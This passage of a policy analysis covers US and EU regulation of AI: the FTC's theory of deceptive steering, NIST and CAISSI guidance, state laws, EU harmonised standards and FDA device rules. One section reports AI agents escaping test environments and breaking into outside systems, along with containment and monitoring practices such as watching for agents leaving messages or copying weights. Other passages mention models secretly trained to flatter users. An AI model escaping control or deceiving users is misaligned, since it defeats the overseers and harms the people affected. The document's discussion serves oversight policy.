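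The Commission is concerned with deliberate design rather than ordinary mistakes. If a model hallucinates, or produces false statements because of technical limitations, the company has deceived nobody unless it misrepresents how often this happens. The reason for a deliberate design does not matter, so a company that steers its system to comply with state law has no defence. The Commission concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but it argues that a state law requiring an AI firm to deceive its consumers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

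A company does not mislead users if it clearly tells them that its system puts another objective ahead of theirs. A sentence buried in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a single notice that later advertising obscures. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), companies would have to disclose such priorities repeatedly and conspicuously.

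### A hiring tool in Colorado

Colorado is a strange target, because its legislators had already abandoned most of the law the president complained about. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the original ban on "algorithmic discrimination" was gone by the time the FTC published its proposal. The revised AI Act, Senate Bill 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending and health care.

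In a joint comment, the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) say the revised act requires developers to supply documentation and businesses that use the tools to notify the people affected. If someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the act allocates fault between the developer and the business. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for.

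Suppose a company sells software for scoring job applicants and advertises that the software finds the people most likely to do well. The software learned from managers' past ratings of their staff. In testing, it recommends 20 of every 100 men and 10 of every 100 women. The company fears it will share the blame if an employer in Colorado faces a discrimination suit, so it adjusts the model until the gap has nearly closed, but it doesn't change its advertisement.

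On the Commission's theory, the company promised the best available prediction of job performance and delivered something else without telling employers. The FTC counts businesses as consumers, and these employers would believe the promise and are paying for accuracy, so all three elements of deception are present. The company adjusted the model under pressure from Colorado's law, so the Commission would say the law conflicts with Section 5 to that extent. But whether the adjustment made the model less accurate depends on how the company closed the gap.

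| Change to the model | Effect on accuracy | If the company says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaps in employment, which turn out not to predict performance | None, or a small gain | No deception |
| Learns from records of work done instead of managers' ratings | Better at predicting good work, worse at predicting managers' opinions | No deception, because the advertisement promised good workers |
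| Raises women's scores until men and women are recommended equally often | Usually lower, if the original measure was sound | Probably deceptive |

The third change fits the Commission's theory best, but the revised act, as the three groups describe it, does not require it. A Colorado employer probably could not use the adjusted scores anyway, because federal law has barred employers since 1991 from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex.

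### Does correcting bias make a system less accurate?

The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the idea that addressing bias makes a system less accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) agrees and gives the example of a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and turns down similar Black applicants. The group says it would be bizarre to call a company deceptive for trying to fix that.

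A system can be accurate by one measure and inaccurate by another. For example, 100 women might all be able to do a job well, but biased managers would rate only 60 of them highly. A model that predicts the ratings perfectly recommends those 60. It is 100 percent accurate about the ratings but only 60 percent accurate about who can do the job well. If the developer corrects the model to recommend 30 more of the women, its accuracy falls to 70 percent on the ratings and rises to 90 percent on who can do the job well.

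The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, cites real systems with such problems, including a LinkedIn algorithm that favoured men because they hunted for jobs more aggressively, behaviour unrelated to their qualifications. It also cites the FTC's own case against RealPage, whose screening tool wrongly linked some prospective tenants to criminal records. In such cases, an anti-discrimination law gives a company a reason to find errors it might otherwise ignore.

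The Commission could answer that it need only show that some corrections lower accuracy and that companies may hide the loss. If a model is already as accurate as it can be on a sound measure, forcing it to recommend two groups equally often cannot make it more accurate and may make it less so. The critics have a good answer to the broad claim that fairness and accuracy are opposed, but not to this narrower one. The narrower claim still needs evidence, and the Lawyers' Committee points out that the FTC cites no documented case in which a company deceived anyone by complying with a state AI law.

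### What users expect

The Commission also has little evidence for its view of what people expect from AI. The three digital rights groups note that it cites no surveys, studies or complaint data, and that its own footnotes suggest users are choosing between different kinds of product. The Commission quotes xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", and Anthropic's claim that its model Claude is trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". A customer comparing the two could reasonably expect Claude to hold back some answers that Grok would give.

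ICLE points out that OpenAI warns users that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and that Anthropic, Google and others also warn of inaccurate output. It doubts that a vague slogan could outweigh such specific disclaimers. The Commission has a fairly good reply, because these warnings are about mistakes and do not tell users that a company has made its output inaccurate on purpose.

EPIC, a privacy group, raises a different objection, arguing that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination, and so cannot be misled when companies comply. The ACLU agrees. But an employer that expects a software company to obey the law may not know that doing so has changed applicants' scores, and that change could affect its decision to buy the software.

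Courts let the FTC identify an implied claim without a consumer survey when the advertisement makes the claim reasonably clear, as in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992). The Commission could rely on this against a company that advertises politically neutral answers and secretly trains its model to favour one party. Its case would be much weaker against a company that had said only that its chatbot was helpful.

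### Free speech

The ACLU and the three digital rights groups also object under the First Amendment. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as protected expression. They argue that a developer makes similar choices when it decides which subjects a model should avoid and which sources to treat as reliable. The government may not correct what it sees as bias in private speech. The joint comment gives the example of an agency ordering newspapers to print a prominent disclaimer whenever they put ideology ahead of accuracy, which no court would allow.

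Disclosure does not solve the problem for these groups. The government can often require a business to publish plain facts about its product, but a notice that a company has put its ideology ahead of the truth is not a plain fact, and few companies would agree that it describes what they do.

The Commission can defend itself by saying that it is only regulating advertising. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* interprets the proposal this way. The proposal's legal analysis covers companies' claims about their models rather than the models' output, so a company may build a left-leaning chatbot as long as it does not promise a neutral one. On this reading, the proposal is probably lawful, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising, but it is also rather modest.

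The trouble comes when the Commission infers a promise from general marketing. Almost any design choice could break a promise to give the "best" answer, and the Commission would then have to decide which answers were best. Its examples cast doubt on whether it would be neutral, since it warns about "so-called 'equity'" but not about distortions a conservative developer might introduce. The joint comment points out that the FTC took no action against xAI in 2025, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

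Free speech matters less for the hiring tool. The ACLU itself distinguishes a chatbot's answers from an automated decision about who gets a job, which is conduct that governments may regulate. The distinction also helps Colorado, because its act covers that kind of decision.

### Can Section 5 displace a state law?

Even if Congress has not said that a federal law displaces state law, a court can find a conflict if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. ICLE supports a uniform national policy on AI but knows of no state AI law that makes complying with Section 5 impossible. The best argument against the Commission's claim of preemption is that the Commission itself allows companies to disclose their objectives. The hiring company could therefore adjust its model and tell employers it had done so, which would satisfy both Colorado and the FTC.

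TechFreedom had raised similar doubts in March, before the Commission issued its proposal. It wrote that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law" and that courts have long upheld state consumer protection laws that can operate alongside it. The only preemption case the Commission cites, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), involved a law that gave a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate wholesale natural gas rates, which is very different from a general ban on deceptive practices.

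Arnold & Porter expects the Commission to argue, as a fallback, that Colorado's law obstructs federal law. The Commission could say that the Colorado law pushes developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to explain to users, which makes hidden distortion more likely. That is a weak ground for displacing a statute. A sales tax likewise tempts shopkeepers to hide sales, but it does not conflict with laws against fraud.

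Another problem is that the document is a policy statement. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission tried to enforce principles from one of its policy statements against the internet provider Comcast, and in 2010 an appeals court threw the order out because a policy statement cannot create regulatory authority. Since *Loper Bright*, the FTC would also have to persuade a court of its reading of Section 5, and its preemption argument is only a few sentences long. ICLE suggests that the Commission may only have meant that obeying a state law is no defence to a charge of deception. That narrower claim is correct, and a court would probably accept it, but it would leave Colorado's act in force.

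The proposal could still change what companies do, because an FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court. The Lawyers' Committee fears that businesses will respond by cutting back their efforts to comply with civil rights laws. Arnold & Porter warns that the risk extends beyond large developers to businesses that adapt another company's model for their own customers.

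### Training, steering and refusals

The Commission writes as if a model had a natural, accurate state that a developer might steer it away from. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) calls this a fundamental misunderstanding of how AI systems are built, and the three digital rights groups explain why. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. At that stage it reflects the text, including its falsehoods, and is not much use for answering questions. In post-training, developers teach it to answer, to take turns in a conversation and to stop. They often ask people which of several outputs they prefer and train the model to produce more like those. Every useful chatbot has been through this process, so the FTC has no unsteered version to use as the standard.

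The Commission might reply that it objects only to steering models away from what users want, while most post-training steers them towards it. That distinction is sensible for teaching a model to answer questions, but less helpful when users want different things or when accuracy competes with caution or brevity. The Commission admits that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

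Safety training often deliberately steers a model against the user's wishes, as when it refuses a request for working malware. The Commission made some allowance for this in a footnote, which the ACLU quotes, saying that consumers would not expect output that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment". This exception covers child sexual abuse material. But the First Amendment often protects technical writing even on dangerous subjects, so the exception may not cover much of the technical information that developers most want to withhold, such as laboratory methods that could help someone make a biological weapon.

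Open refusals should still be safe from a deception claim, because users can see that the system has not done what they asked, and companies publish many of their rules, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Hidden safeguards carry more legal risk. A developer might train a model to answer questions about pathogens vaguely, without saying so, because an open refusal shows an attacker what to work around. The user would then mistake a deliberately worse answer for the model's best, which is very close to what the Commission calls deception. A general notice that the system limits its help on dangerous subjects might be enough, but the Commission has not said how specific a notice must be.

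The digital rights groups would prefer companies to disclose facts, such as the sources of their training data or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins). These disclosures would expose some kinds of steering, but not what a model had learned in post-training, where developers do much of their safety work.

The FTC is unlikely to sue anyone over a safeguard against biological weapons while its stated concern is ideology. But its reasoning applies to any objective that users do not expect, and a future majority that considered safety training ideological could use it against such training. A different majority could apply the same reasoning to chatbots that companies secretly train to flatter people or keep them talking. The Lawyers' Committee lists the pursuit of engagement among the motives that already distort what AI systems tell consumers.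 Such a case would be closer to the FTC's traditional work than a dispute with Colorado, because the company would be misleading its customers for profit.

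## Standards bodies in the United States and Europe

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes technical advice that companies are free to ignore, and unlike the FTC, it cannot take them to court. In Europe, two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write AI standards that are also voluntary. Lawmakers have nonetheless attached legal consequences to both the advice and the standards. For example, European authorities must presume that a company complies with the EU's AI Act if it follows an officially cited standard.

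### NIST and its AI Risk Management Framework

Congress founded NIST in 1901, as the National Bureau of Standards, because American industry lacked reliable weights and measures. Its staff still work mainly on measurement science, and they help companies agree on voluntary standards for products from concrete to encryption software. NIST has no power to punish, so a company can show it a flaw in a product with little fear of a penalty. This is probably one reason engineers are willing to talk to it.

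Congress asked for NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework in the same 2020 statute that defined AI, so the framework did not begin as policy by default. A firm that adopts the framework divides its work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their policies. To govern the risk, it names the people responsible for the chatbot and decides how many errors it will tolerate. It then maps the ways the chatbot could do harm, for example by telling a customer that a policy covers flooding when it does not. To measure the risk, staff ask the chatbot several thousand test questions and count the wrong answers. The insurer then manages the risk by fixing the chatbot, limiting the subjects it may discuss or withdrawing it. NIST breaks these four functions into 72 more specific outcomes. One is that somebody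 has the responsibility and the means to switch off a system that behaves in ways its owner did not intend.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sets no maximum error rate and expressly leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. An insurer could tolerate one wrong answer in twenty from its AI system, or one in a thousand, and follow the framework either way. Hospitals and toy companies can therefore both use it, but it gives a court little to measure a company against.

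### How state laws give NIST's advice legal force

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids a few practices, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. A company that finds its own violation can claim a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. The NIST profile, published in 2024, lists 12 risks and about 200 actions for reducing them.

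Rewarding companies for looking for their own mistakes is sensible, but the defence probably matters less than it seems. Most of the Texas prohibitions apply only to a company that intended the harm, and such a company is unlikely to have a diligent review process.

The Texas legislature also tied the defence to the "most recent version" of the profile, so its conditions change whenever NIST revises the document, without another vote by the legislature. In his July 2025 AI Action Plan, the president told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework. A similar edit to the profile would change what a Texas company must do to qualify for the defence.

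California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The law names no particular document, so the developer chooses which standards to adopt, but it must then follow its published framework. If it promises to follow NIST's advice on shutting down runaway agents and then disables its shutdown system, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

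SB 53 also has a more direct way to make federal guidance binding. Developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may designate a federal guidance document as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the document is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this option violates California law if it doesn't follow the federal document.

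These state laws may not last. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would displace some of them, including SB 53, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). After safety advocates criticized the draft, the company said it would revise that part. NIST's advice can matter even in states without AI laws, because a judge in a negligence case may look at voluntary standards to decide whether a company took reasonable care.

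### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

A small centre at NIST, which has had three names in three years, handles the agency's work on frontier models. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models and write guidance on their safety. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no statutory power to compel access.

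In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre kept its testing role but was to concentrate on national security risks, such as AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. That September, the centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance and security.

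By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change very likely follows from the president's September order on what agencies should call AI.

Although the centre's name has changed, it still tests models with the developers' consent and writes voluntary guidance. But officials created and redirected it without a statute fixing its tasks, so a later commerce secretary could change its focus again or close it. A company deciding whether to share an unreleased model therefore has to consider who may be running the centre in two years.

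### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued joint advice on AI agents that escape control during training or testing. The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks, and CISA advises on civilian ones. Over the summer, agents from several companies had left their test environments and broken into outside systems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing such environments.

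*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that defeat the limits its operator has set. Moving money or operating a machine without authorisation qualifies, and an agent's actions may qualify even if they harm nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases where a hacker tricks an agent, because the agent is following someone's instructions. The agencies also define a near-miss, in which no incident occurred but one was foreseeable or imminent.

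| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls on agents<br>2. Staff and procedures ready for an incident |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and protecting the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
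| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying the government<br>10. Sharing information publicly |

The advice on technical controls is the most concrete. Companies should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their security. Engineers testing how well an agent can hack should run it on a computer that they discard afterwards, give it only the tools it needs, and let it contact only approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They should tell the agent plainly what is off limits and have a way to stop it quickly. They should also look for places where it could leave messages for other agents, copy a model's weights, or run a model unobserved.

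The agencies also recommend drills, outside auditors and a way for third parties to report an agent's behaviour. According to Johnson, they want senior executives to hear about the risks and then help decide whether to pause or restart a project.

The hardest recommendation for companies to follow may be not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress in October that companies now depend almost entirely on AI for this because agents produce far more records than people can read. Human reviewers could check samples and the most serious alerts, but a company that followed the advice would still need many more reviewers or fewer agents.

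The agencies tell each company to set its own criteria for incident severity, and they list a common severity score as future work. Some of the practices may apply only to more severe incidents, so two companies could have the same escape and disagree on whether to tell the government.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the document leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies included affected parties in the eighth practice but wrote mainly for the companies that train and test agents. A business needs to know how to recognise an agent that has entered its network and whom to call, and it may have no relationship with the agent's developer.

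More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and the agency published its findings in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents as one of the next steps. Many companies' security teams already use those guidelines, so they would be a good way to spread the October advice beyond the largest AI developers.

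### How the AI Act relies on private standards

The European Union has used technical standards to supply the details of its product laws since 1985. Legislators write broad "essential requirements", for example that a toy must be safe, and standards bodies work out what this means for the paint and the small parts. There are now more than 3,600 such standards, in sectors with about €1.5 trillion of annual trade, according to johansen.se's *When the technical meets the political*.

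The EU chose the same method for the AI Act, its general law on AI. The Act's strictest rules for AI systems that companies may still sell apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses students. In its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how a requirement passes from the Act to a standard:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, which are associations of national standards bodies. It did so for AI in May 2023, before the Act was final, and again in 2025.
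2. A joint committee of the two organisations, called JTC 21, drafts the standard. Commission officials attend its meetings and comment on drafts, but they do not vote or write the text.
3. The national standards bodies invite public comments on the draft and then vote on it.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard satisfies the Act and its own request. If so, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
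5. The European Parliament or a member state may still object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

Once the reference appears in the Official Journal, the document is a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must start by assuming that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may instead prove compliance another way, but this is expensive and uncertain. For certain biometric systems, a company that does not fully apply the relevant standards must also pay an outside body to assess the product, which it could otherwise have assessed itself.

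In practice, following the standard can be a company's only way to show compliance, as the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* points out. The European route therefore comes much closer to requiring companies to follow the standard than either American route does.

| | Texas | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | Standards that the developer selects | Harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal |
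| Benefit of following it | A defence, if an internal review found the violation | None in itself, but the developer must keep its published promises | Presumption that the product meets the requirements covered |
| Position of a company that ignores it | Needs another defence if the attorney general sues | Must still publish its approach to standards | Must prove compliance by other means |
| Government check on the document | None by Texas | None by California, unless it designates federal guidance on incident reports | Commission review before citation |

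A standard accepted under one legal system may not help a company under another. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and a Texas company could probably rely on it as a recognised framework. The European Commission rejected it as a way of meeting the AI Act's rules on quality management because the two mean fundamentally different things by "risk". The standard largely covers risks to the organisation's own objectives, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights.

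### Late standards and later deadlines

The committee took much longer than the EU had planned. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the high-risk standards and then the extended deadline of August 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

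The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products the EU already regulated. In mid-2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing the missing standards as one reason. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

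The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, and a company can use it to organise its procedures, responsibilities and records. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The other requested standards, including those on accuracy and human oversight, were still in development that month.

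The postponement was reasonable from a company's point of view, since few small firms could have worked out the Act's general terms on their own. But people turned down by a faulty hiring system will wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protection, largely because a committee of volunteers did not finish on time. When standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself instead. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gap.

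### Accuracy, from the Act to a company's checklist

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the legislators did not define "appropriate". The system must also perform consistently throughout its life. The company must state in the instructions for use the system's level of accuracy and how the company measured it.

Under the Act, systems that classify emergency calls are high-risk. One example is software that listens to calls and alerts the dispatcher when a caller seems to be describing a cardiac arrest. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 calls concern a real cardiac arrest. One version of the software catches 48 of them but raises 150 false alarms, so it classifies 84.8 percent of calls correctly. A second version catches only 35 but raises just 20 false alarms, so it classifies 96.5 percent correctly. Software that never raised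 an alarm would classify 95 percent correctly.

By the simplest measure, then, the second version is more accurate, although it misses 15 cardiac arrests and the first misses two. A standard has to specify which errors the company must count. The Commission will check that the standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests are reproducible. JTC 21 has not finished its accuracy standard, but the requirement could pass through the stages roughly as follows.

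| Article 15 of the Act | What a standard could add | The company's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| An appropriate level of accuracy | Count missed emergencies and false alarms separately, on calls like those the system will receive | Test on recorded calls from the region; report results by language; have the medical director approve the limits |
| Consistent performance throughout the system's life | Repeat the test after any significant change | Test again before each update; compare with the previous version |
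| Accuracy stated in the instructions | Give the measures in a common format | Print both error rates and describe the test calls |

The quality management standard helps with the last column, because the company needs a procedure specifying who runs each test and who may stop a release. The company assesses its own compliance for this kind of system. Its staff complete the checklist, keep the records for inspectors and sign a declaration that the product complies. An authority investigating later would start with those records.

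### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The example also shows why critics object to leaving these choices to a private committee. Engineers can say how to count missed cardiac arrests, but their training doesn't prepare them to decide how many false alarms an ambulance service should accept to catch one more case, a choice that affects who gets help. If the software does worse on callers with a foreign accent, the committee would also have to decide how large a difference is tolerable. The European Ombudsman wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones, because the Commission had asked them to help protect fundamental rights.

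Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, filed the complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. The group argued that large technology companies dominate JTC 21 and that the public cannot see whom the committee's experts work for. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes and its members' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients.

The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of those specifications. If the committee followed the conflict-of-interest rules that govern the Commission's own expert groups, firms that sell AI could not take part, and the committee would lose much of its knowledge of how the systems work. Standards also depend on consensus, which gives companies that helped write a standard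 a reason to follow it.

The Commission also disputed that industry dominates the committee. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This may understate industry's presence, because an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, which was part of the original complaint. The Commission has no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

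Consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business organisations have a formal place in the process, and the EU partly funds their participation. The small-business group leads the working group for the standards on risk management and quality management, and the trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. But the unions receive only about €366,000 a year from the EU for all their standards work, not only AI. A large technology company can spend more than that on a few specialists who attend every meeting.

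The Commission's argument is persuasive about measurement but much less so about acceptable risk. The committee cannot avoid the problem by leaving out numerical limits. If its standard only required companies to choose a suitable limit and record their reasons, the manufacturer of the emergency software would decide how many missed cardiac arrests were acceptable. NIST's framework already has this effect, since each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. It would be better for the Commission or the legislators to set the few limits that mostly concern rights, through common specifications if necessary, and for the engineers to decide how to test for them.

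### *James Elliott* and *Public.Resource.Org*

The EU's Court of Justice has twice considered the legal status of harmonised standards. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) concerned stone that a builder had bought for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building, and the parties disagreed about whether the stone met a harmonised standard. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret a standard that a private organisation had written.

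The court held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference appears in the Official Journal. It relied on the Commission's control over the process, including the Commission's duty to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". The court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not settle whether the stone was good enough under the contract of sale. By the same reasoning, a company that follows an AI standard would gain protection against regulators but not necessarily against a customer who sues over a faulty product.

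*Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024) arose after two nonprofit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four standards, most of them on toy safety. CEN sells its standards and claims copyright in them, and the Commission refused. A lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned it in March 2024. The judges found an overriding public interest in disclosure (Euronews, 2024), since the standards were part of the law and people must be able to read the law.

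Neither ruling opened the committee's meetings to the public. The Commission reads the 2024 judgment as covering standards only after they are cited in the Official Journal, because a draft has no legal effect. This is a fair reading of the judgment, but by the time anyone can read the final standard for free, the committee has made the choices that critics care about. The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it must refuse access to minutes and experts' contributions, because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they will not see which arguments the committee has already rejected.

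The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to work more openly and suggested several ways to do so.

### Frontier models without a harmonised standard

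The standards in progress at JTC 21 cover high-risk uses, not the general-purpose models that many products now depend on. The AI Act places separate duties on the developers of those models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for the models, according to the European Parliament. Instead, the Commission points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice. Signing the code is a practical way for developers to show what they do, but only a harmonised standard can give them a presumption of conformity.

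The American document of October 2026 may therefore give the most detailed advice on containing a frontier agent during a test, but no federal agency can enforce it. In California, a developer that promises in its published safety framework to follow the advice becomes legally bound to do so, so a cautious lawyer might well recommend against making that promise.

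## The Food and Drug Administration and medical AI

Unlike the Copyright Office, the FTC and NIST, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to let a product go on sale. Congress gave it this power over medical devices in 1976, and its staff have had fifty years to learn how a faulty test or a badly run trial can hurt patients. The FDA is expert in its own field, which makes it the best case for leaving AI to existing regulators. But its power over a product depends on what the company intends the product to do, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots do not sell them as medical products.

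### Intended use

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. This applies to software as well as physical instruments. The FDA infers the maker's intention mainly from the product's labels and advertising, though its design can also count. A wristband sold to track a jogger's pulse is not a device, but the same wristband becomes one if the company sells it to detect an irregular heartbeat.

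In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took several kinds of software out of the definition, including patient records and programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and have nothing to do with disease. It also took out some clinical decision support, meaning software that advises doctors and other health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions that such software must meet to escape review:

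1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition may be the hardest for a language model to meet. The model can always produce reasons for a diagnosis, but they may not be what led it to that diagnosis, and a busy doctor has no easy way to tell. Congress also let the health secretary bring decision-support software back under review, after public notice and comment, if the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

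The FDA revised this guidance and its guidance on wellness products on 6 January 2026, and reissued the first document on 29 January. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI. They also consider it unusual that the agency made changes of this size without first asking for public comments.

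Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift and notes that the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation. Covington is probably right about decision support, because the four conditions are in the statute and the FDA cannot rewrite them. The agency has more freedom over wellness products, because it has long chosen not to enforce the rules against low-risk devices, and a commissioner can widen or narrow that policy without Congress. To benefit from it, companies must limit their claims to general wellness and avoid specific diseases, according to Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support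 Software* (2026).

### Three routes to market

A company whose software counts as a medical device usually needs the FDA's authorisation before selling it, unless the risk is very low. There are three main routes to authorisation.

| Route | When a company uses it | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already lawfully on the market | The new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the old one |
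| De Novo | The device is new in kind, but its risk is low or moderate | General rules and special conditions, such as a required type of testing, can control the risk |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high, as with many implants | Scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |

After a De Novo decision, other companies can use the new device as the comparison for their own 510(k) applications.

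The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. About three quarters are for radiology. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 entries in an earlier version, or 96 percent, came through the 510(k) route. The other 52 took harder routes. The 510(k) share has probably not changed much since.

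Similarity to an existing product is a sensible test for a new bandage but a less reassuring one for AI, because two programs that do the same job may have been trained on data from different patients and make different mistakes. A company can also compare its product with one that the FDA cleared the same way, so a long line of products may rest on very little testing in patients.

A significant change to a device normally requires a new application, which makes it difficult to improve a model. To avoid this, the maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes what the maker may want to change, how it will test each change and what result would stop the release. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any update that stays within it.

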